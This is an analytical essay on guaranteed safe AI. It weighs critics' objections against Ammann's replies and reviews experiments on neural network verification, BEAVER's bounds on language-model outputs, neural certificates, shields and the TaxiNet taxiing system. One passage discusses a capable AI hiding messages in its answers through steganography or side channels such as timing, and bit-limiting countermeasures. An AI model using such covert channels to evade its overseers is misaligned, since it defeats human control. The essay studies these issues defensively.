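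Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint is that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. He is right that the problem moves, but a list of threats is also a model of the world, written in prose. Neither a list nor a formal model includes threats that nobody has thought of, but a computer can check combinations in a formal model. If 20 components can each work or fail, there are more than a million combinations, too many for a team to discuss one by one.

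### Unknown starting conditions and unpredictable people

Dickson next objects that even a perfect model needs detailed data about the current state of the world, which nobody can collect for something like a human body. Ammann answers that a model that predicts a range of outcomes can also start from a range of possible starting states.

Whether this works depends on how fast the ranges grow. For the braking car, a one-metre error in the starting position adds one metre to the required gap. If the car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², an error of 1 m/s in the starting speed adds about four metres. Both are easy to allow for. In a chaotic system, small errors multiply, and one that doubles every day grows from a millimetre to about a kilometre in 20 days. The model can still be sound, but its predictions soon become too vague to use. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind and recommends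 the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

She makes a similar distinction for human behaviour. The approach suits problems in which individual choices average out, such as electricity demand. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given few minutes, the number that do will almost always be between 99,000 and 101,000, so nobody has to predict any one household. But the averaging fails when people act together, for instance at half-time in a televised football match, and it would also fail if an attacker switched on thousands of appliances at once. A sound model of the grid has to allow for both possibilities.

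Averaging doesn't help with a chatbot, because a single conversation can harm someone, and the harm depends on who that person is. Dickson said not to expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. Ammann concedes the critics' point that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, since natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

People remain part of the environment even when an AI system only schedules power stations, because engineers read its answers. A very capable system might hide messages in those answers (steganography). Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit per answer. If 1,024 schedules were equally acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits, and a hundred such answers could convey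 a thousand. Where uniqueness is impractical, she would limit the total number of bits.

The suggestion is clever because it replaces a model of the human mind with a count of bits. A commenter on her post noted that it assumes people are safe from any hidden message shorter than some number of bits, and that nobody knows the number. A system's response time or energy use could also carry information. Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work would still be possible under such restrictions. They would probably rule out most of what people now use language models for, since a report or a piece of software almost never has only one acceptable version.

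### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The critics' favourite example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The two propose blocking the attack at every stage. An AI system for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

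Taken literally, this requires a proof that a particular sequence will not hurt anyone. Dickson took this to mean simulating an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds compared the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that biologists cannot yet identify about 40% of the RNA found in people, and that the calculations would also require quantum chemistry. Neither Ammann nor Omohundro defends the literal version.

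Ammann defends the narrower test described earlier, which checks only whether a viral protein can help the virus enter a human cell. It needs no model of organs, symptoms or the immune system. If the virus has 30 proteins and human cells display about 3,000 on their surfaces, there are about 90,000 pairs to check. This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough.

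However, the test is sound only if viruses always enter cells through pairs of proteins, and some don't. Influenza attaches to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell's surface, so a model with only proteins might miss it. Herpes simplex uses four of its proteins together, and checking them one at a time could miss their joint effect. Modellers could add sugars and groups of proteins, but the 30 proteins form 27,405 groups of four, so the work would grow quickly. Even a perfect version of the test would miss toxins and viruses that destroy crops.

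The test would also flag useful sequences other than gene therapies. Ammann says a search for anything that binds to the proteins in human cell membranes would catch useful drugs. Insulin, for example, works by binding to one of these proteins, and the cell then takes it in. Several Covid vaccines contain instructions for making the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells.

Ammann's rule allows a flagged sequence if an antibody works against it, so the spike protein would probably pass. But an antibody in a database doesn't protect anyone, so her plan also involves making antibodies where patients receive care and searching large numbers of biological samples for dangerous sequences. The scheme's safety therefore depends on a public health system, and a proof about proteins cannot show that hospitals will get the antibodies in time.

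In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says he and Tegmark wanted a body such as a biosafety board to draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper to stop an AI system from making anything else. He says they were not proposing an automatic way to decide which sequences are safe. The 2023 paper doesn't mention such a list when it describes the attack, so the critics' reading was reasonable.

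This version is much easier to verify because the gatekeeper only has to compare two strings of letters, and existing methods can prove that a program does so correctly. The board would have to handle the difficult biology instead. A sequence of 300 letters has 900 variants that differ from it by a single letter, so a laboratory studying those mutations would need 900 approvals. An attacker could also order permitted pieces and join them. With 100 permitted pieces, there are ten billion ways to put five in a row, if pieces can be repeated. Ammann would therefore analyse the sequences that someone could assemble at a laboratory bench, and the board would have to do something similar.

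So the critics are right about the original wording. Verification could still reliably enforce a list, which would be valuable if AI systems were placing the orders, but biologists would have to decide what goes on it.

### Dietterich's open world

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, makes a more general claim in a comment that Ammann quotes. He says that safety in an open world cannot be proved because the proof would need perfect "epistemic uncertainty quantification". Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Engineers can measure how often a camera mistakes a bin for a child and allow for that error, but they cannot measure the error rate for a kind of vehicle that nobody has invented yet.

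Ammann replies that a specification needn't cover safety in general. It can define which conditions a system may enter in one setting, and a backup controller can take over before the system leaves them. This reply partly misses Dietterich's point, because the backup also needs to identify what is on the road.

Runtime monitors have a similar limitation. A car can check the assumption that its brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² by measuring its own deceleration, but it can't use its camera to check that the camera detects every obstacle. Adding radar helps, except with objects that neither sensor can detect.

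A rule to keep a minimum distance from every object avoids part of the problem, because the software doesn't have to recognise new kinds of vehicles. But it still has to allow for how they might move.

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, treats safety in an open world as a problem of continual control. Operators look for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions the system was designed for, then adapt the system. In his view the design is never finished. This fits well with Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to approve a system for a limited time and then verify it again. Dietterich is right that no proof can make a car safe against everything, but a conditional proof can still reduce the number of things its operators have to watch.

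### Writing down what people mean by safe

Another common objection is that nobody can formally specify the intended meaning of safety. Ammann answers that the specification doesn't have to contain everything people value. Engineers can often pose a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the system must reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. A grid controller, for instance, might have to restore power to a city while keeping the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

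A controller could satisfy that specification by leaving a hospital without power. Engineers can add a rule about hospitals once somebody notices the problem, and later perhaps one about water pumps. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to find such gaps by generating surprising examples that the current rules permit. This should help a great deal with grids, where engineers would recognise a bad outcome when they saw one, but it can't show that the list of rules is complete.

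Ammann also argues that other approaches to AI safety have the same gap between what people intend and what they write down, and that a formal specification at least lets everyone see what was written. It is less clear how the words affect behaviour in a method such as Constitutional AI, where developers train a model on principles in ordinary language. Being able to see the specification is an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because few people can read formal logic. Barwise warned that translating an English description into formal notation often introduces errors and usually makes it harder to follow. A public debate about a specification would probably use an English version, and someone would have to check that it matched the formal one.

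### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson asks how a buyer with a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser would know that the physical machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no secret backdoor. This is Fetzer's gap between abstract and physical objects again, with the added possibility that someone is trying to deceive the buyer.

Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication. In a typical scheme, software produces a short fingerprint of a program, which changes if anyone alters the program. The proof certificate includes this fingerprint, and a secure chip in the machine signs a statement that the machine is running a program with a matching fingerprint. A customer can check the signature remotely. The method works well against a swapped program, but only if the chip reports accurately. Ammann acknowledges that being really confident also requires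 trusting that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Omohundro argues that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can reach a system only through its intended digital channels. Defending against physical attacks requires a model of the device and a proof covering a whole class of attackers, which he says goes beyond today's common practice. Paulson lists overheating and attacks that lower a chip's voltage among the things that still need testing. Dickson's objection therefore holds against a certificate on its own. A buyer would also need inspections and tamper-resistant hardware, and rival governments would presumably demand more of both than a hospital would.

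### Competition from machine learning and the scope that remains

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can replace machine learning. He would use explicit programs wherever they perform better, but he expects learned systems to remain better at some tasks, and those systems would still pose risks. Tegmark and Omohundro had acknowledged that learned translators and chatbots outperformed anything people could code, and their plan relied on AI to turn learned algorithms into ordinary programs.

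In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says there is no need to eliminate machine learning if a gatekeeper checks the network's outputs. This largely answers the objection about performance and avoids proving anything about billions of network weights, which Hatfield-Dodds considers intractable. But the gatekeeper needs a specification for each task, so it is least able to check the learned systems that do best at open-ended tasks.

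Hatfield-Dodds also thinks "tool AI", which answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, is unstable. A few lines of code can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. A gatekeeper in the robot would still check every action, but someone could build a robot without one. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to require all providers of powerful hardware to block programs that lack a proof. Omohundro has since noted that even small models running on phones may become capable enough to cause harm, which would make such a rule much harder to enforce.

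After all these concessions, Ammann's case rests on narrower uses, such as electricity grids, supply chains and verified software for critical infrastructure. She is also explicit about which AI systems she has in mind. They would be capable enough to greatly help someone who wanted to cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. The aim is to contain such a system and still get useful work from it, without having to change its goals. She argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage from hostile people or AI systems. (Dickson doubts that AI will make the necessary modelling cheap in time.)

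Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. The criticism is still fair, because verifying a grid controller does not make the assistant on an engineer's laptop safe. The best reply is Dougherty's point that hardened infrastructure leaves a dangerous AI system with less to attack, but that is an argument for infrastructure security.

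Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the position paper and had the chance to co-author it. He called the agenda "vaporware", and another commenter objected that the paper was less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds wanted a demonstration project, even if it meant losing his bet.

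## Experiments on verifying neural networks and controllers

Even with a perfect world model, someone still has to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably in it. Researchers have tried this on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of their tools combine bound propagation and case splitting, which a very small network can illustrate.

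The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2.

ReLU replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves any other number unchanged. Suppose the specification requires y never to exceed 1.

The simplest kind of bound propagation passes a range of values through each operation. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows h1 and h2 both to be 1, which no input can cause.

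Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 fixes the problem. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1. The best current tools carry linear formulas like these through the network. In a deep network the small errors in the formulas build up, so the tools also split cases, recompute the bounds for each case and split again wherever the bounds are too loose.

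Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten give up to 1,024, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A tool can avoid splitting a ReLU into two cases if the bounds on its input show that the input is always positive or always negative. For example, if x1 is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.2, a ReLU with input x1 − x2 always receives a positive number, so the tool needs to check only one case. Smaller input ranges let the tool rule out more cases this way, so it is much easier to prove something about tiny changes to one photograph than about all photographs.

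### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues set out to verify properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which together formed an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network takes five numbers describing a drone and a nearby aircraft and recommends either a turn or "clear of conflict", meaning the drone can stay on course.

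Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It uses one variable for each ReLU's input and another for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Many of the ReLUs did not need splitting.

With this method, Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always recommends "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. These proofs are useful checks on the advice, but they do not show that the aircraft will not collide. Showing that would also require modeling how both aircraft move after the advice and whether the drone follows it.

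*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original calculations took anywhere from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner often needed about two seconds per question, and it proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

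### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The contest is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of questions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

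| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows a rule throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance when demand varies slightly | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Chatbot question filters | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a question's paraphrases gets the right label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
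| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 45 |

A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about VGG16 but only 62% of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and a tool has to bound them all. The competition's transformers were unusually easy to verify, because the designers had reduced the number of layers and replaced an operation that is hard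 to verify.

The 94% depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Almost a third were about the small chatbot filters, and without those the winner's share falls to 91%. However, several designers had removed questions that a basic method could answer. The figure is good evidence of progress on these problems, but it doesn't show what share of real networks anyone could verify.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to be less accurate, which limits how much the proofs improve safety. One set of questions used state-of-the-art image classifiers trained in this way. A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value correctly labelled 57% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. For 35% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no such change would alter the correct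 label. With a limit of 2/255, the figures were 84% and 66%.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from another and one from the winner. A tool called Agate had 955, but its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote Vibecheck over two months, directed by two researchers at Stony Brook University.

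A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can test by running the network. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the overall winner. The question designers had filtered out questions with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets of questions. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would expose false ones.

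Rounding is another problem because it can change the answer when a property is close to failing. Many tools reason about exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers with limited precision. The organisers therefore don't penalise a counterexample if the network's output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, but they don't let it overrule another tool's proof. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so the two tools must have given opposite answers to at least one question, yet neither received a penalty.

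### How far these properties are from "does no harm"

Most of the image problems concern whether a small change to a picture can change its label. A proof covers only small changes to one picture, and it doesn't show that the original label was right. One set of problems involves slight movements of a robot's camera indoors, which are more realistic than arbitrary noise. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set, but the camera could move only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotate by 0.00025 degrees.

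The chatbot filters address a more recognisable safety problem. They detect when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether the chatbot is human. The designers turned each question and many paraphrases of it into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing them all. α,β-CROWN found a misclassified point in 61% of the boxes, though some of those points may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Even when a filter is proved correct for a whole box, a user can phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. A perfect filter would still only identify the question and would not check the chatbot's answer, which is what could cause harm.

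The power-grid questions are perhaps the most encouraging. Their properties come from limits that engineers already use, such as how much power a line can carry, so researchers don't have to define "safe" from scratch. The network proposes generator settings, and the tool bounds how badly those settings could violate the limits. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions, although each covered only small variations around one pattern of demand.

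### Whether a language model's weights are intractable

Hatfield-Dodds's first reason for thinking formal verification overrated was that model weights are intractable. He said in 2024 that even a "very small" model with a few billion parameters is wildly larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. He added that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant.

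The competition results mostly support his point about size. A model with three billion parameters is more than 20 times as large as VGG16, and it is a transformer, the type on which the tools did worse. Verifiers usually reach large networks by giving up completeness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so they answer "don't know" more often. Work such as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) tries to spread the calculation over many processors, but extra processors don't tighten a loose bound. His point about rounding seems overstated. The cruise-control disagreement shows that rounding matters near the boundary of a property, but a proof with a comfortable margin can hold despite small rounding errors, and some tools account for rounding explicitly.

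Gagandeep Singh, the Illinois researcher who spoke at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars in May 2026, is more optimistic. In the abstract that Lummis circulated, he argues that people wrongly dismiss formal verification as unscalable for frontier AI, and he calls for substantial investment in it. His strongest evidence is a tool that gives sound bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on five models.

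BEAVER runs the model on one fixed prompt, without analysing its weights, and tracks the probability of each possible response. Suppose the prompt asks for someone's private email address. At the start, the chance of an acceptable response could be anything from 0 to 100%. BEAVER follows the most likely continuation first, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a separate program checks each finished response. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 40% and the violations 25%, the true chance of an acceptable response is between 40% and 75%, because the other 35% belongs to responses BEAVER has not yet explored. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops, and more computation can only narrow them.

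Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt "risky" if the chance of a violation was above 10% and "safe" otherwise. They used 300 prompts per task, with system instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. On a test for toxic language, they proved that 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, leaving 20 undecided. A method that sampled random responses with the same computing budget proved only 34 risky. Each prompt took about two minutes. On a test for insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts remained undecided for each model, and at most 59 were proved safe.

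They also tested two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

It is possible to prove something useful about a model with billions of parameters, so Hatfield-Dodds's claim was too broad if he meant that nobody could. But the guarantees are narrow. The responses had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Responses were checked using a list of email addresses, a set of rules for spotting insecure code and, for toxicity, another neural network. Even a "safe" prompt may produce a violation 10% of the time, which is little protection against a user who keeps trying.

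BEAVER's most serious limitation is that it works only on fixed prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can run the model on all of them. A related tool, *Lumos* (2025), draws independent random prompts from a formally described collection and gives statistical guarantees about the whole collection. These help estimate how often ordinary users will meet a problem, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. BEAVER is better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, which still helps a developer decide whether to release it.

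### Neural certificates

For a controller that acts repeatedly, the property to be proved usually concerns a whole run. Engineers can prove it without checking every possible run if they find a suitable function of the system's state. One such function, called a barrier function, is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and can never go from zero or negative to positive in a single step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the braking car, the invariant gives a barrier function equal to the distance needed to stop minus the gap to the obstacle.

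A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a goal, as when a drone returns to a steady hover after a gust. The function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreases as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

These functions can be very hard to find by hand, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. Training uses examples of how the system moves from one state to the next, and penalises the network wherever the function breaks one of the conditions. A checker then searches the whole model of the system for a violation. If it finds one, it adds that case to the training data and training repeats. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how it was found.

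Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, applied this idea to computer hardware, with funding from Safeguarded AI. In one example, a buffer repeatedly fills with seven packets and empties, and the goal is to prove that it always becomes full again. A suitable function equals 14 just after the buffer has been full and drops by one at each clock tick, reaching 1 when the buffer is next full. The value cannot fall forever, so the buffer must eventually become full again. In their experiments, they trained small networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons to find such functions.

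They compared their method with existing model checkers on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours per task. Their method completed 180 tasks (93%), the best commercial tool they tested completed 156, and the two leading academic tools completed 117 and 57. About 70% of the tasks took less than a minute of training, and checking usually took longer than training. Only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample.

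The 194 tasks were variations on only ten circuit designs, and results varied a lot from one design to another. Giacobbe and colleagues' tool solved none of the ten tasks based on a video controller, because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved them all. On a simple data transmitter, their tool took minutes and the others finished in under a second. Circuits are also ideal for verification, because a circuit's description gives its exact behaviour at every clock tick and the only neural network is the certificate.

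Two sets in the 2026 competition tested certificates for moving systems. One, cersyve, covers standard control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. For each question, a tool must determine whether a certificate keeps the system within its limits throughout the permitted range of states, which is much more demanding than checking the surroundings of one image. Three tools settled all 12 questions, with time limits averaging about a minute and a half. Six certificates passed and six failed. The designers supplied a version of each certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the failures were presumably the earlier versions.

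The other set of questions tests whether a neural controller can stabilise a drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, proving 68. No other tool settled more than nine. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per question. A small neural network trained to imitate the physics computed the drone's motion, so a proof covers the real drone only if someone also bounds that network's error.

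The claim that a system never enters an unsafe region is much closer to "does no harm" than a claim about image labels, because it describes what happens in the world. But these experiments model very simple worlds. Describing a drone that can move in all three dimensions takes 12 numbers instead of six, and describing a street full of pedestrians takes far more.

### Certificates when outcomes depend on chance

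In windy conditions, it may be impossible to guarantee that a drone will never hit anything. A reach-avoid supermartingale instead gives a lower bound on the chance that a system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. Like a Lyapunov function, it must decrease, but only on average. It must also be much larger in unsafe states than at the start.

Suppose a robot is one metre from home and ten metres from home there is a cliff. Each step takes it a metre closer to home with probability 2/3 and a metre closer to the cliff with probability 1/3. Give the robot a score of 1.9ᵏ when it is k metres from home. The average score after one step is the current score multiplied by

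(2/3)/1.9 + (1/3) × 1.9 ≈ 0.984,

so it shrinks by about 1.6%.

The score starts at 1.9 and would be about 613 at the cliff, or 323 times as high. A non-negative quantity that never grows on average has at most a 1 in 323 chance of ever reaching 323 times its starting value, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 323 chance of turning £1 into £323. The robot's risk of falling is therefore at most 0.31%. Because the score steadily shrinks on average, the robot also can't wander forever, so it gets home safely with a probability of at least 99.69%. The exact risk of falling is about 0.1%, a third of the certificate's bound.

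A neural network can learn such a score, and a checker tests its average over all possible gusts from every relevant state, which is harder than checking a single next step. The bound no longer applies if the wind is stronger than the model assumes. For example, if the chance of a step towards the cliff were 1/2, the average score would grow by about 21% per step and the certificate would fail.

### Shielding reinforcement learning

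In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some errors can be dangerous. A shield blocks any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. It can operate both during and after training, so the system can learn without making dangerous errors.

To build a shield, an engineer starts with every state that is not itself unsafe and removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe action, so the engineer repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose a car can change its speed by one square per turn, then moves that many squares, and crashes if the gap to a wall falls to zero. With a gap of 1 and a speed of 2, even braking leads to a crash, so the engineer removes that state in the first round. With a gap of 3 and a speed of 3, braking avoids a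 crash this turn but leaves a gap of 1 and a speed of 2, so the engineer removes that state in the next round. At a speed of 3, a gap of 4 is enough, because the car can brake every turn and stop after the gap shrinks to 2 and then 1.

During training, the shield lets the learner do anything that keeps the car inside the remaining set. The black-box simplex design by Mehmood and colleagues applies the same principle to controllers in general, but checks a backup plan at each step instead of computing the whole set in advance. In the F-16 experiment described earlier, simulated aircraft nearly collided when neural networks alone controlled them, but stayed apart when this check was added.

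Like a gatekeeper, a shield largely avoids the problem of intractable weights, so the learner could be a network of any size. The computation required depends instead on the number of states in the world model. If six numbers describe the system and each can take 100 values, there are 10¹² states, and with 12 numbers there are 10²⁴. Designers can group similar states together, but the shield then blocks some safe actions, as with any over-approximation.

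## Experiments with learned world models

The proofs and shields in these experiments all took a world model as given. Engineers can write one for a circuit from its design, or for an electricity grid from known physics. But nobody can derive from physics the images a camera will record on a runway at dusk, so researchers fit that kind of model to data or have an AI system write it. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, that someone still has to show that the model matches the world, applies most to such models. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from several studies of one task, using a camera to steer an aircraft on the ground.

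### TaxiNet in the simulator

Boeing's experimental system takes pictures from a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. A hand-written controller turns those two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the line.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the taxiing system in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, which could be up to 8 m off the runway centerline. In each of more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

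TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was puzzling because the pictures were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture after noon, and the problem disappeared when they turned shadows off in the simulator. They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so perception errors caused all the failures.

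Retraining on more varied scenes raised the success rate to 82%. Another version, trained on more evenly spread scenes, left the runway in only 0.6% of runs but still couldn't handle the intersection. Simulation, rather than proof, revealed that the aircraft's own shadow was a hazard. Few engineers would have listed it in advance, which supports Dietterich's view of open worlds.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

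A proof about the whole system needs some model of the camera and the network. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both with a table of how often the network is wrong. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled pictures.

In 7,035 of the pictures the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead. TaxiNet's estimate was "straight" for 67.5% of these, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%. Whenever the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, the estimate is therefore drawn at random with those probabilities. The controller responds to the estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next position. An existing model checker can calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. One calculation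 for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

This is a good answer to the objection that network weights are intractable, because the table stays the same size however many parameters the network has. But the guarantee depends on the table's accuracy, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are representative and that conditions do not change. The entries are also estimates, and when the researchers tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final result, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

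Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the assumption about conditions matters in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They split the pictures into bright and dark groups and made a table for each group. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Over 40 steps from a good starting position, the calculated chance of drifting more than 8 m from the line or turning more than 35 degrees off it was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark.

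With a single table for all the pictures, the answer was 30.7%, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The single table also models the light as changing at random from one step to the next, but real darkness lasts for the whole journey.

Watson and colleagues proved that, for any sequence of k bright and dark stretches of 20 steps each, the chance of an error is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ, provided the aircraft starts in a suitable position. For five stretches the bound is 84%, which is too high to be much use. They warn that their model is coarse and that its probabilities should not be taken literally.

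Comparing conditions is more useful, because an operator can ban the bad ones. A simulated race car that also used a neural network for perception had a 33.8% chance of an error on a track with four left turns and a 6.9% chance on one with four right turns. A designer might therefore allow only clockwise tracks. This supports Ammann's reply to Dietterich that a specification can limit where a system operates, but somebody first has to notice which conditions matter. TaxiNet would need another table for the intersection.

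Verification can also avoid error rates entirely. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows TaxiNet's estimates to be wrong in any way and looks for conditions on them that would keep the aircraft safe. Because this is an over-approximation, it does not depend on the lighting. However, Watson and colleagues point out that such conditions don't measure the risk if the network fails to meet them.

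### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) kept the perception network in the proof and replaced only the camera, using a generative model trained to draw the runway as the camera would see it. (Sydney Katz is not the Guy Katz who worked on Reluplex.) They studied the same taxiing task with a smaller network. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variation, such as where the painted dashes fall.

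Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network that existing verifiers can handle, because its input is four numbers instead of a picture. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and had a verifier bound the steering angle in each. They used those bounds to work out every cell the aircraft could reach next.

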